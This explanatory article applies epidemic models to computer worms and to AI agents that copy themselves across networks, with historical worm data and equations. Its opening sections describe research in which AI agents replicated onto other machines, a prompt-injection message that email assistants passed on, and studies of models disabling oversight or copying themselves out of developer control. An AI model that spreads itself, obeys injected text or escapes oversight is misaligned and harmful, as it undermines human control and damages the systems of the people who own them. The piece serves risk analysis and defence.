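# Modeling how self-directed AI cyber agents could spread across networks

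## What is a computer worm, and how could an AI agent behave like one?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person acting at each step. Worms have caused problems on the internet since 1988, and since the 1990s researchers have modeled their spread with equations from epidemiology, the study of how diseases move through a population. In 2026 several research groups showed AI agents copying themselves between machines in closed test networks and working out how to get into each one. It is unclear how well the older equations would predict the spread of such agents outside a laboratory, because researchers developed them for much simpler programs.

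### Worms and the weaknesses they use

Worms mostly get into computers through other people's mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to infect or take control of a computer, typically without the owner knowing. These definitions come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Halstead and Righetti add that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks that require different skills. The payload is the part of a malicious program that does what the attacker ultimately wanted, such as encrypting files for ransom. Some worms have no payload but still cause disruption through the network traffic they create.

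A patch is a software update that fixes a vulnerability. It protects a machine only after someone installs it, which can be long after the flaw becomes public. The time between disclosure and installation is the patch window, and many past worms spread during it.

Halstead and Righetti use the word "worm" a little more broadly than the definition above. They include the email worms of the late 1990s, which needed somebody to open an attachment before they could go any further. Worms that need no such help can spread much faster, since they never have to wait for a person to read their email. (A virus, in the strict sense, is different again: it attaches itself to another program and runs when that program runs.)

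Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to get wide press attention on 2 November 1988. The Morris worm got into machines through flaws in two common network programs, easily guessed passwords, and logins that some computers accepted from one another without a password. Code Red, in 2001, used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Slammer, which infected most of its victims within minutes in 2003, used one in Microsoft's database software. WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017, used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in April of that year. NotPetya could also reuse login details from machines it had already infected. In each case, someone chose the worm's ways in before releasing it, and the worm could not infect a machine that had none of those weaknesses.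 Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw used by each of the last four worms before that worm appeared.

### Attacks fixed in advance and attacks worked out on the spot

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions. The model writes a command, a tool runs it, and the model uses the text that comes back to choose the next command. The model's abilities depend largely on its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. The developer then cannot see what the model is doing or turn it off.

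*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) examines worms driven by agents of this sort and distinguishes encoded logic from generated logic. A traditional worm uses encoded logic, meaning that its author wrote the attack in advance, based on assumptions about the target. Where those assumptions are wrong, the attack fails. Giving the worm more exploits helps only up to a point, because it can try each one in turn but cannot interpret an ambiguous result or devise a new approach. An adaptive worm uses generated logic, in which the agent examines the target machine, forms a guess about where the weakness lies, and revises the guess when an attempt fails.

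The difference matters most for weaknesses that come from how a system is set up rather than from bugs in a product. A documented software flaw has a catalogue number and usually a patch, but an unchanged factory password or a service accidentally left open to the network has neither, and such weaknesses vary between organisations. Worms with encoded logic could exploit a few simple ones, as the Morris worm did with bad passwords. Finding them in general takes open-ended exploration that used to require a person.

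Guan and colleagues also make an economic argument. Tailoring an attack to one organisation is slow and expensive for skilled human attackers, so they tend to save it for valuable targets. A traditional worm costs almost nothing per extra machine, but it only works on machines vulnerable to its exploits. They argue that an adaptive worm removes this trade-off between tailoring attacks and spreading cheaply.

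That seems broadly right, though their experiment supports a weaker version of it. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine on their test network, and none of the machines ran active defences. They had also written a good deal of fixed software around the model to make up for its shortcomings, so the worm was part encoded and part generated. Real worms would probably be mixtures too.

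A worm built with the help of AI is easy to confuse with an AI agent that behaves like a worm. Halstead and Righetti mainly consider people who use AI to develop powerful exploits and then put them in a worm. They deliberately limit their analysis to worms that cannot change their own code after release, as an agent would. Such worms might be much more common or more damaging than earlier ones, but they run on logic coded before release, so the older models should describe them about as well as they described Code Red.

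### Three things that people call AI worms

The phrase "AI worm" now refers to three different things. Each needs something different to keep going, which determines who can stop it.

Security researchers worry most about **an agent that brings its own model**. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe a worm that either carries its model weights as it spreads or downloads them again from a public site, then runs the model on the machines it has infected. The worm that Guan and colleagues built also brings its own model. Euronews (2026) reported on another example, a study from May in which AI models used vulnerabilities to copy a model onto other servers. In some of those tests, a commercial model installed a model from Qwen, an open-weight family, so "self-replication" was a slightly loose description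 because the commercial model did not copy itself.

An agent of this kind needs hardware able to run the model somewhere among the infected machines, but not on every one. In the network that Guan and colleagues set up, copies on weak devices could pass their requests to infected machines with stronger processors. The agent does not depend on an AI company, so no company can cut it off by closing an account. A public site could withdraw the model files, but that would do little about copies already in circulation. Defenders would therefore have to act on the infected machines and the network between them.

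A large model's size helps defenders. At two bytes per parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights), a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look very suspicious. This argument is weaker for smaller models. On the same assumption, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes, and Zhou and Freeman think that models of roughly this size may be only months away from replicating on household devices such as TV boxes, which usually nobody monitors. They base this forecast on how fast small models have been improving, and it could be wrong in either direction.

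**Some AI agents could reproduce by copying only their text files.** Many agents consist of a general-purpose framework, which is free to download, plus a few text files that set out the agent's instructions, personality and memory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026, works like this. The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another total around 50 kilobytes. The agent would need to put those files on another server and start the framework there, while the model would keep running on the servers of whichever company hosts it. The agent may not need to break into that other server, since it could rent it.

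*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into four abilities: getting hold of the model's weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to keep copies going, and holding on to those machines without coming back under human control. An agent that copies only text has an easier task because it can skip getting the weights, which may be the hardest part for a closely guarded commercial model. But it has running costs and depends on several outside suppliers. The company that hosts the model can refuse its requests, the company that rents out the server can switch it off, and a payment firm can block its funds. None of these measures is a complete solution, because an agent might move to another supplier, and a growing number of firms host open-weight models. Still, one request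 to any of these suppliers could stop many copies at once, and there is no comparable way to stop an agent that brings its own model.

**A message that gets AI assistants to pass it on.** An AI assistant that handles email reads incoming messages as text, and it sometimes treats text in a message as an instruction to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the instruction leads the assistant to include the same text in messages it sends, other people's assistants may read it and do the same. The text can spread this way without anything breaking into a computer or any agent moving. Guan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cohen and colleagues that demonstrated such a self-copying message among AI email assistants. They regard it as a forerunner of their own worm rather than an example of the same thing, because the language model is the environment the message spreads through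 and does not plan the attack.

A self-copying message depends on assistants that read text from strangers and can send messages without anyone's approval, so patching the underlying computers would not help. The firms that build and run those assistants can do the most to stop it, by filtering incoming text or asking a person to confirm outgoing messages.

### "Self-directed" and "coordinated"

An AI agent is self-directed, in the sense that matters for its spread, if no person picks its next target or approves its next step. It can still be following a goal that someone else set. Guan and colleagues gave their worm the objective of taking over as many machines as possible, then left it alone. They did not instruct it to improve itself, but it sometimes rewrote parts of its own code after an attempt failed. The people who launch such a worm may therefore set its goal and still be surprised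 by how it pursues it.

Traditional worms such as Code Red are self-directed too, in the minimal sense that nobody steers them, but an AI agent can also choose its methods.

Coordination is how copies work together. The copies of Code Red worked independently, and many wasted effort on machines that another copy had already reached. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, copies shared what they had found and divided up the targets. They did this without a leader or a central machine that defenders could have removed to stop the rest.

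### Being able to spread and having a reason to

Most of the published experiments measure whether an agent can replicate when told to. There is much less evidence on whether one would do so without being told. AISI cites studies in which advanced models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of their developers' control to reach a goal. It suggests that a lack of ability, rather than motivation, may be the main thing preventing this in the real world. But those studies put models in artificial situations, and some behaviour in AISI's own 2025 tests points the other way. Models sometimes refused a task after noticing that the environment was simulated, or quietly skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

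Euronews reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, have all named self-replication as a warning sign, because a system that can spread may become harder to control. That concern applies whatever the motive for spreading.

In any case, a person can supply the reason. According to Halstead and Righetti, individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this too hard for most of them, but Halstead and Righetti expect many would try again if AI made it easy. One expert in the Live Science article thought criminals using AI agents to speed up what they already do were a more realistic near-term concern than a model roaming the internet by itself. An outbreak may not need a hostile author. A friend of Morris said Morris wrote his worm just to see if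 it could be done. It did far more damage than he intended, largely because he had set it to copy itself about one time in seven onto machines that already reported an infection, and the extra copies slowed many of them to a halt.

### What an epidemic model does

Motive also has no place in an epidemic model, except in so far as it affects how often outbreaks begin. Nor does the model contain any code or any account of how an infection happens. It takes in a few numbers:

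- how many machines the worm is able to infect and has not yet infected, which are the susceptible hosts;
- how many machines are infected at the start;
- how many susceptible hosts one infected machine infects per hour or per day early in the outbreak, which is the contact rate;
- what share of the infected machines people clean, isolate or switch off in the same period, which is the removal rate.

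The model produces a curve of the number of infected machines over time. The curve shows how long that number takes to double, when the outbreak peaks, and roughly how many machines it eventually reaches.

Whether a worm outbreak grows depends on how many other machines each infected machine infects, on average, before somebody removes the worm. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out, though it may do some local harm first. If it is 2, one infection leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth generation has about a thousand. Growth slows as more attempts reach machines that are already infected, and the number of infected machines levels off, which is known as saturation.

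The result can't be more accurate than the numbers used to produce it. For Code Red, the susceptible hosts were computers that ran a particular piece of Microsoft software without a particular patch, and researchers could estimate their number fairly well. For a self-copying message, the hosts would be AI assistants. For an agent that copies only its text files, they would be servers the agent can rent or get into, for as long as some company keeps answering its requests. Hosts for an adaptive worm are even harder to count because the number of machines it can infect depends partly on how capable the agent is. A list of unpatched computers would therefore give only part of the total.

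## How do the classic models predict a worm's growth?

The simplest model of a worm outbreak, which epidemiologists call a susceptible-infected model, divides vulnerable machines into those already infected and those not yet infected. Its single equation described the early growth of Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003 very well, but described their later stages rather badly.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemiology to computer viruses in 1991. Because viruses then spread mostly on shared disks, they used models in which an infected machine could reach only some of the others. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, argue that these models no longer suited worms, most of which could reach any target directly over the internet. A simpler equation covers that case, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet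 in Your Spare Time*, fitted it to Code Red.

### The logistic equation

Suppose that N machines are vulnerable to a worm and that a is the share of them that already have it. K is the contact rate per hour. The number of new infections in a short time dt is then

N da = (N a) × K (1 − a) × dt

N a is the number of machines that are spreading the worm. Each of them infects K others per hour at first, but only K (1 − a) once a share a already has the worm. When a reaches three quarters, for example, three out of four vulnerable machines that a copy finds are already infected, and each copy causes only a quarter as many new infections as it did at the start. Dividing both sides by N and dt gives

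da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here t is the time in hours and T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Changing T shifts the curve earlier or later, and K sets how steep it is.

Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, compared this curve with their own measurements of the worm. They used 360,000 vulnerable machines, a K of 1.6 per hour and a T of 16:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. Those values are enough to calculate the whole outbreak:

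| Time (UTC) | Infected machines | New infections per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 24 | 0.7 |
| 12:00 | 600 | 16 |
| 14:00 | 14,100 | 360 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 | 2,400 |
| 18:00 | 345,900 | 360 |
| 20:00 | 359,400 | 16 |

Until about 14:00, growth is close to exponential. The number of infected machines rises roughly 24-fold every two hours, because (1 − a) is still nearly 1 and each new copy infects about as many machines as the one before it. At 14:00, 96% of the vulnerable machines are still clean. Two hours later, half of all vulnerable machines are infected.

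The worm adds machines fastest at 16:00, when half of them are infected, because the product a(1 − a) is largest when a is one half. The rate at that point is K N / 4 machines per hour, and in the equation it falls from then on. Zou and colleagues write that the spread begins to slow when about 80% of the machines have the worm, which is roughly where the bend becomes obvious on a graph.

After the turning point, growth slows as the network approaches saturation. The second half of the curve mirrors the first, so the last few hundred machines take about as long to infect as the first few hundred.

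N does not appear in the final equation, and Staniford and colleagues point out that the speed depends only on K. But Code Red tried internet addresses at random, so K itself depended on how common vulnerable machines were among those addresses. Zou and colleagues make this explicit by writing K as β × N, where β is the rate at which one infected machine infects a given vulnerable machine. If owners had patched half the vulnerable machines beforehand, K would have been half as large and each doubling would have taken twice as long.

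### Fitting the curve to Code Red

The model first appeared on a security mailing list, less than eight hours after Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to do. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread*, called the model "late night, hasty math" and asked for better data.

The data came from Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service, who had counted the attempts to contact web servers on one network. The count was about 13,000 an hour overnight, then rose to 16,819, 36,589, 116,083 and 295,348 in successive hours before levelling off a little above 500,000. Each infected machine tried random addresses at a fairly steady pace, so attempts on any one network should have risen in proportion to the number of infected machines worldwide. Staniford adjusted the model's curve by hand until it matched the data, and got a K of 1.8 per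 hour.

The equation also helped to show that a new version of Code Red was spreading. An earlier version had been circulating for about a week, and security researchers had found a bug that made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. Staniford reasoned that such a worm would grow slowly and linearly, since newer copies would only repeat the work of older ones. Eichmann's counts rose far too quickly for that, so Staniford concluded that somebody had released a corrected version that morning. Researchers later confirmed this by taking the new worm apart.

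Moore and colleagues had a wider view, monitoring about one in every 256 internet addresses and recording when each infected machine first tried to contact one of them. In less than 14 hours they counted more than 359,000 infected addresses. New infections peaked at just over 2,000 a minute. The equation predicts a peak of 2,400 for a K of 1.6 and 2,700 for a K of 1.8. That is good agreement for such a simple model, but the measurements are weakest around the peak, which matters most for this comparison, because a filter on a campus router cut off the main monitor at 16:30 UTC and the backup data had a half-hour gap soon afterwards.

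Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, more slowly than in July. That day Staniford (2001), in *Re: CodeRed Activity*, estimated K at about 0.75, and the 2002 paper gives about 0.7. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues attributed the slowdown to patching and inferred that the number of vulnerable machines was a little under 40% of July's.

That is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the August outbreak, which is 77% of the July total. The worm's shutdown in July cut that outbreak short, which may explain some of the gap. Counting addresses is also an imperfect way to count machines, because many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one machine can be counted more than once. It seems safe to say that patching slowed the worm, but the 40% figure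 is less certain than it looks.

### Did Code Red double every 23 minutes or every 37?

During exponential growth the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.693 / K. A K of 1.8 per hour gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, and a K of 1.6 gives 26 minutes. Yet Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, and repeat the figure in their journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003).

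The likely reason is a mistake in converting K to a doubling time. One hour divided by 1.6 is 37.5 minutes, which is 1/K, the average time that one infected machine takes to infect one more. New copies start spreading immediately, so in that time the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. It would only double if new copies sat idle until all the existing ones had made their next infection.

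The Slammer figures show the same pattern. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy of Slammer initially infected 7 machines per minute (give or take 1), and they treat this as equivalent to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Sixty seconds divided by 7 is 8.6, whereas ln 2 / K gives 5.9 seconds. They do not show their working, so the 8.5 seconds may have come straight from the data, in which case the rate should be about 4.9 per minute instead of 7.

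Eichmann's counts of Code Red's attempts provide a check on its doubling time. With the overnight background subtracted, attempts grew about sevenfold from one hour to the next early in the outbreak, then 4.4-fold in the following hour, as saturation began to slow the growth. A doubling time of 23 minutes means sixfold growth per hour, and 26 minutes means fivefold. A doubling time of 37 minutes would mean only about threefold growth, which is clearly too slow to match the counts.

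In five hours of exponential growth, one infected machine becomes about 8,000 if the number doubles every 23 minutes, and about 280 if it doubles every 37. Anyone using Code Red as a benchmark for newer worms should probably use the 23-minute doubling time.

### Removal and the threshold at 1

In the logistic equation no machine ever recovers. To allow for people cleaning machines or switching them off, let g be the removal rate and let a stand for the share of vulnerable machines that have the worm right now. If s is the share still susceptible, then

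da/dt = K a s − g a

At the start, s is nearly 1, so the right-hand side is close to (K − g)a. The outbreak grows if K is larger than g and shrinks if K is smaller.

The reproduction number follows in one more step. If people remove the worm at rate g, an infected machine stays infected for 1/g hours on average. It infects K others in each of those hours, so early in the outbreak it infects this many in total:

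R = K / g

R is above 1 exactly when K is larger than g. For Code Red, with a K of 1.8 per hour, holding R to 1 would have required removing the worm from about 3% of infected machines every minute, which means cleaning each machine an average of 33 minutes after infection. At half that removal rate, R would have been 2, and the outbreak would have doubled every 46 minutes instead of every 23. If cleaned machines had also become permanently immune, the worm would eventually have reached about 80% of the vulnerable machines rather than all of them.

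Zou and colleagues describe the standard version of this model, which epidemiologists call the Kermack-McKendrick model. Machines go from susceptible to infected to removed and never go back. The number of infected machines rises only while s is greater than 1/R. If R is 2, the outbreak peaks when half the vulnerable machines are still susceptible, and it cannot start if half of them are immune from the beginning.

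White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, used the same idea but called K the birth rate of a virus and g its death rate. In their model, a cleaned machine could catch the virus again. They simulated 100 machines. When the birth rate was five times the death rate, the virus spread and then levelled off, with new infections balancing removals. (Under uniform mixing, the equations give a balance of 80 infected machines.) When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and died out.

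White and colleagues add that a virus above the threshold can still die out by chance while few machines are infected. In the simplest version of the model, an outbreak that starts from one machine has a 1/R chance of dying out this way, or one in five when R is 5. Smooth curves like the logistic one leave this out because they describe averages over large numbers of machines, so they predict the first few infections poorly.

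IBM also had evidence from several hundred thousand real PCs, among which White and colleagues had tracked virus incidents for six years. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had appeared in any of those incidents. According to *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an earlier IBM paper, this was partly because many viruses were below the threshold. This evidence fits the model but is indirect, since a virus might also be rare because hardly anyone had released it. The viruses that did spread took months or years to become common.

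Whether a cleaned machine is immune depends on how it was cleaned. Code Red stayed in memory, so restarting a computer removed the worm, but an unpatched computer could be reinfected as soon as it was back online. Moore and colleagues report that on 19 July many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. Zou and colleagues prefer the model with permanent immunity for worms because people usually patch a machine when they clean it. Real outbreaks probably include both machines that become immune and machines that can be reinfected.

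### Where real worms left the curve

Code Red departed from the logistic curve in its final hours. The attempts that Eichmann and others were recording fell steadily from 20:00 UTC until the worm shut itself off at midnight, whereas a logistic curve can flatten but never fall. Zou and colleagues attribute the decline to people patching, filtering and disconnecting machines during the day, and to the worm's own traffic, which disrupted some routers and slowed its spread. The logistic equation leaves out both effects, but their model includes them, with a rate of patching that changes during the outbreak.

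The two models give different estimates of how far Code Red had spread. Staniford and colleagues thought that the worm had reached most of the machines it ever would by a few hours before midnight. Zou and colleagues estimated that it had reached only about 60% of the susceptible machines online by 19:00 UTC. Their model has the advantage of matching the decline at the end of the day, but the 60% is the model's output, not a count. It also depends on how many machines people were removing from the outbreak, and the record on this is somewhat unclear. Zou and colleagues cite Moore and colleagues as finding that "many" infected machines were patched, restarted or filtered during the day, but Moore and colleagues wrote "a few".

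Both models fit the early data because, while growth is exponential, an outbreak that will stop at 300,000 machines looks just like one that will stop at 600,000. At that stage, hardly any copies are reaching machines that are already infected. Early counts can therefore give a good estimate of K but almost no information about N. Anyone forecasting an outbreak's final size in its first hours has to get N from another source, such as a survey of how many computers run the vulnerable software.

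Slammer's growth stopped matching the logistic curve much sooner. The worm appeared slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 machines, reaching more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues compared the curve with records from DShield, which pools reports from many networks. The curve fitted extremely well until the worm's traffic abruptly stopped rising.

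Slammer's growth slowed because the network ran out of bandwidth. After about three minutes, the worm was making more than 55 million infection attempts per second across the internet, and many connections could carry no more. Some networks failed altogether. New copies had to compete with existing ones for the same capacity, so each copy infected fewer machines per minute than the early ones had. This lowered K in the equation. The factor (1 − a) doesn't capture this effect, because it only accounts for copies finding machines that already have the worm.

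By a rough calculation, a simple logistic model that starts with one infected machine out of 75,000 and has a K of 7 per minute passes 90% in just under two minutes. If the doubling time really was 8.5 seconds, it takes 2.7 minutes. According to measurements, the real worm reached 90% within ten minutes, so the slowdown delayed it by at most about eight minutes.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the network, but Moore and colleagues found that the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before even the earliest filters were in place. Cleaning the average machine within an hour of infection would not have stopped the spread either, because with a K of 7 per minute, the reproduction number R would still have been about 420.

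Researchers could not directly count the machines Slammer infected in its first few minutes, because a flaw in how the worm picked addresses meant that some copies would never try the ones being watched. They had to work from the total volume of attempts instead. The most accurate record, from the University of Wisconsin, cut out temporarily after two minutes and 40 seconds, shortly before the worm's traffic peaked. The slowdown appears in several data sets and is not in doubt, but its exact timing is less certain.

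### Assumptions behind the equation

Staniford and colleagues were open about most of the approximations they had made. The simple model depends on five.

- The set of susceptible hosts is fixed. Nobody patches a machine, adds a new one or turns one off for the night while the worm is spreading. This is reasonable for a few hours and poor for a few weeks, as Code Red's slower return in August suggests.
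- Every infected machine is equally likely to infect every susceptible one, which epidemiologists call uniform mixing. Code Red came close to this on the open internet because it chose addresses at random, though Staniford and colleagues had to leave out private networks behind firewalls. Floppy-disk viruses did not come close. White and colleagues found that when people share software mainly within small groups, growth can be nearly a straight line, so a worm's way of finding targets and the layout of the network both affect the curve.
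- The contact rate is constant. K is the same for every machine, whatever its processor, connection or location, and it stays the same throughout the outbreak. Slammer's did not.
- Infection is instant, and a newly infected machine starts infecting others at once. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, lay dormant for a day on each machine before it began to spread. A delay like that slows growth, but it leaves the reproduction number unchanged unless people remove the worm during the wait. Moore and colleagues warn against assuming that CodeRedII's delay would have kept it from reaching many machines.
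- Copies are independent. They neither help one another nor get in one another's way, apart from finding machines that already have the worm. The early version of Code Red broke this assumption because its copies all repeated the same search, and Slammer broke it because its copies competed for network capacity. Both worms spread more slowly as a result. Cooperation between copies, as in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, could push the error in the opposite direction.

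## How do target-finding and network layout change the curve?

The logistic equation treats every vulnerable machine as equally easy to reach. The accuracy of that assumption depends on how a worm searches for targets and which machines the network lets it contact. Either can change how long an outbreak takes to get going, how fast it then spreads, or how many machines it eventually reaches.

### How past worms found their targets

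*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) classifies worms partly by how they find machines to infect. Four of its categories cover most well-known outbreaks, and some worms, such as Nimda in 2001, combined several.

A worm that scans at random tries internet addresses without knowing whether anything is there. This mainly affects the contact rate, for which Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, give a formula:

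K = r × N / 2^32

In this formula, r is the number of addresses one copy tries per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. Code Red spread more slowly when it returned in August 2001, after many owners had installed the patch, which fits the formula.

Some worms try addresses close to the infected machine's own more often than distant ones. The contact rate then varies across the network, and the worm can infect more machines in total because a copy that gets past a firewall then finds the machines behind it. Staniford and colleagues describe both effects for CodeRedII, which spread quickly in parts of the internet with many vulnerable machines and inside private networks.

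An attacker can also prepare a list of likely victims before releasing a worm. This shortens the slow start but doesn't change the later growth. Weaver and colleagues knew of no worm that had used such a list by October 2003. The usual example now is the Witty worm of 2004. It spread far too fast in its first ten seconds for random scanning to explain, though researchers disagree about the cause.

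Finally, some worms look on the infected machine for contacts, such as an address book or a file listing other computers. The pattern of these contacts affects both the contact rate and the final size of the outbreak, because the worm can't reach a machine that isn't listed on any infected one. The Morris worm worked this way in 1988, when the internet had so few computers that random scanning would have found almost nothing. Records show that viruses from the late 1990s, many of which travelled by email, spread more slowly and caused much smaller outbreaks than uniform mixing predicts.

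### The Witty worm

The Witty worm began to spread on the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time. It used a flaw in firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems, which had announced the flaw and released a fix only the day before. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) reports that no earlier worm had followed an announcement so quickly.

Shannon and Moore estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines, compared with at least 75,000 for Slammer, and that the number of active machines stopped rising after about 45 minutes. Some accounts say half an hour, perhaps because Shannon and Moore write that Witty took 30 minutes longer than Slammer. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) gives 75 minutes, but that is also the length of the recordings it analysed.

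The count of 12,000 may be low. The security company F-Secure pointed out that Witty overwrote random parts of the disk, wrecking many machines before they had sent much traffic. The company also noted that other infected machines were behind firewalls that could have hidden them from outside observers.

Witty also missed some vulnerable machines. Kumar and colleagues analyzed how it generated random addresses and found that it could never produce about 10% of internet addresses. These were spread fairly evenly across the internet, so random scanning could not reach roughly one vulnerable machine in ten, however long the outbreak lasted.

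### Why being rare did not protect Witty's victims

When vulnerable machines are rare, a random attempt is unlikely to find one, which may be why people who used uncommon software had considered themselves fairly safe from worms. But K depends on the attempt rate, r, as well as the number of vulnerable machines, N, so a high r can offset a small N. Witty sent its attempts as fast as each machine's connection allowed.

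Witty had about one thirtieth as many vulnerable machines as Code Red, but each copy made an average of 357 attempts per second, while Code Red's K of 1.8 per hour implies only about 6. Witty therefore had a K of about 3.6 per hour, twice Code Red's, because each copy made 60 times as many attempts with a thirtieth as many targets to find. At the outbreak's peak, the average was 970 attempts per second, which gives a K of about 9.8 per hour.

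The higher K, 9.8, fits the record better. Shannon and Moore counted 160 infected machines after 30 seconds. From there, a logistic curve with a K of 9.8 reaches 90% of 12,000 machines in about 40 minutes, while one with a K of 3.6 takes about 110 minutes. A single K is a crude summary because most copies made fewer than 60 attempts per second, and a minority with very fast connections raised the average.

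The vulnerable software would have had to be much rarer to keep Witty from spreading. Half of the infected machines were inactive 12 hours after the outbreak began, mostly because Witty had crashed them. If machines dropped out at a constant rate, about 6% of those still active did so each hour, which gives a reproduction number of about 60 even with the lower K. Since K is proportional to N, the reproduction number would have fallen to 1 only if the internet had contained about 200 vulnerable machines instead of 12,000.

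### Did Witty have a list?

Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. They calculated that the chance of one copy infecting so many by random scanning was less than 1 in 10^607, and concluded that the attacker had either listed the machines in advance or already controlled them. Starting from 110 machines instead of one skips nearly seven doublings, so the worm had almost no slow start.

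Kumar and colleagues traced the machines that Witty infected early to a single US military installation. These machines ran the ordinary Witty program, which suggested that the attacker had not controlled them beforehand, so the researchers concluded that the attacker had used a list of targets.

The security blog Errata Security (2014) explains Witty's curve differently. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all traffic sent to a large block of addresses, so one random attempt anywhere in the block was enough to infect a sensor. On this account, the curve is the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for the sensors, which were infected in seconds, and one for ordinary machines, which took much longer.

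Errata Security's evidence comes from stray data in Witty's packets. Each machine the attacker infected directly would have added its own scrap of leftover memory, which later copies would have passed on. A list of a hundred machines should have produced about a hundred different scraps, but there were only two.

Kumar and colleagues had rejected the sensor explanation because many of the early machines became active before Witty had sent anything to the 65,536 addresses around their own. That objection is weaker if, as Errata Security says, the Army gave its sensors addresses from one range and used them to watch other ranges. The sensor explanation seems somewhat more likely, but it depends on how many sensors the Army had and what they were watching, which Errata Security did not know. If it is right, Witty is not an example of a prepared list. A model with one uniform population would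 miss the first minute under either explanation.

### Firewalls, segments and clusters

A firewall between two parts of a network breaks the assumption of uniform mixing, because an infected machine can reach its neighbours more easily than machines on the other side. Modelers can represent this by splitting the contact rate. Suppose a network has m segments of equal size. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine infects K_in machines per hour in its own segment and K_out in each of the others. If people remove the worm at rate g and cleaned machines can catch it again, the infected share of segment 1 changes as follows:

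da₁/dt = (K_in a₁ + K_out (a₂ + … + a_m)) (1 − a₁) − g a₁

The reproduction number is then

R = (K_in + (m − 1) K_out) / g

When K_in and K_out are equal, the model reduces to the ordinary one. Firewalls lower K_out, and how much that helps depends on how the worm finds targets. If the worm scans at random, perfect barriers between ten equal segments would cut the total contact rate by 90%. They would cut it much less for a worm that mostly infects its neighbours. In that case the barriers mainly delay the outbreak's arrival in other segments and, if they hold, limit its final size.

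Barriers between network segments have to hold very well to contain a worm. If a barrier lets through an average of one successful infection per 1,000 infected machines, and 1,000 machines in a segment catch the worm, the chance that it crosses at least once is about 63%. Nimda got past many firewalls, partly by sending itself as an email attachment, which they let through. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues note in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that almost every machine within a company's network can usually contact every other. Uniform mixing may therefore be a good approximation inside a segment even when it is a poor one for the whole network.

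Vulnerable machines are also clustered on the open internet. Abu Rajab, Monrose and Terzis (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of Distributed Worm Monitoring*, took about 632,000 addresses that had made suspicious connections to web servers and found that a small share of address blocks contained most of them. They then simulated a worm that preferred nearby addresses. The worm took about 1,000 time steps to infect all the machines when they were spread evenly, but fewer than 200 with the real clustering. The exact ratio is uncertain because the addresses came from three months of logs, during which some machines would have changed address. Still, a model that ignores clustering could make this kind of worm appear several times slower than it is.

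### Can an outbreak spread however weak it is?

In the uniform model, an outbreak dies out if the reproduction number is below 1. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) found that this threshold can vanish when a few machines have very many connections.

In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, the viruses that spread at all often lasted for many months but never infected more than a tiny fraction of computers. A model with uniform mixing can produce this pattern only if nearly every surviving virus happens to be just above the epidemic threshold, which seems unlikely.

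Let λ be the rate at which an infection passes along one connection, divided by the removal rate, and let k be the number of connections a machine has. In their follow-up, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, give the threshold as

λ_c = (average of k) / (average of k²)

The number of connections is squared because a machine with many connections is more likely to catch the infection and, once infected, has more ways to pass it on.

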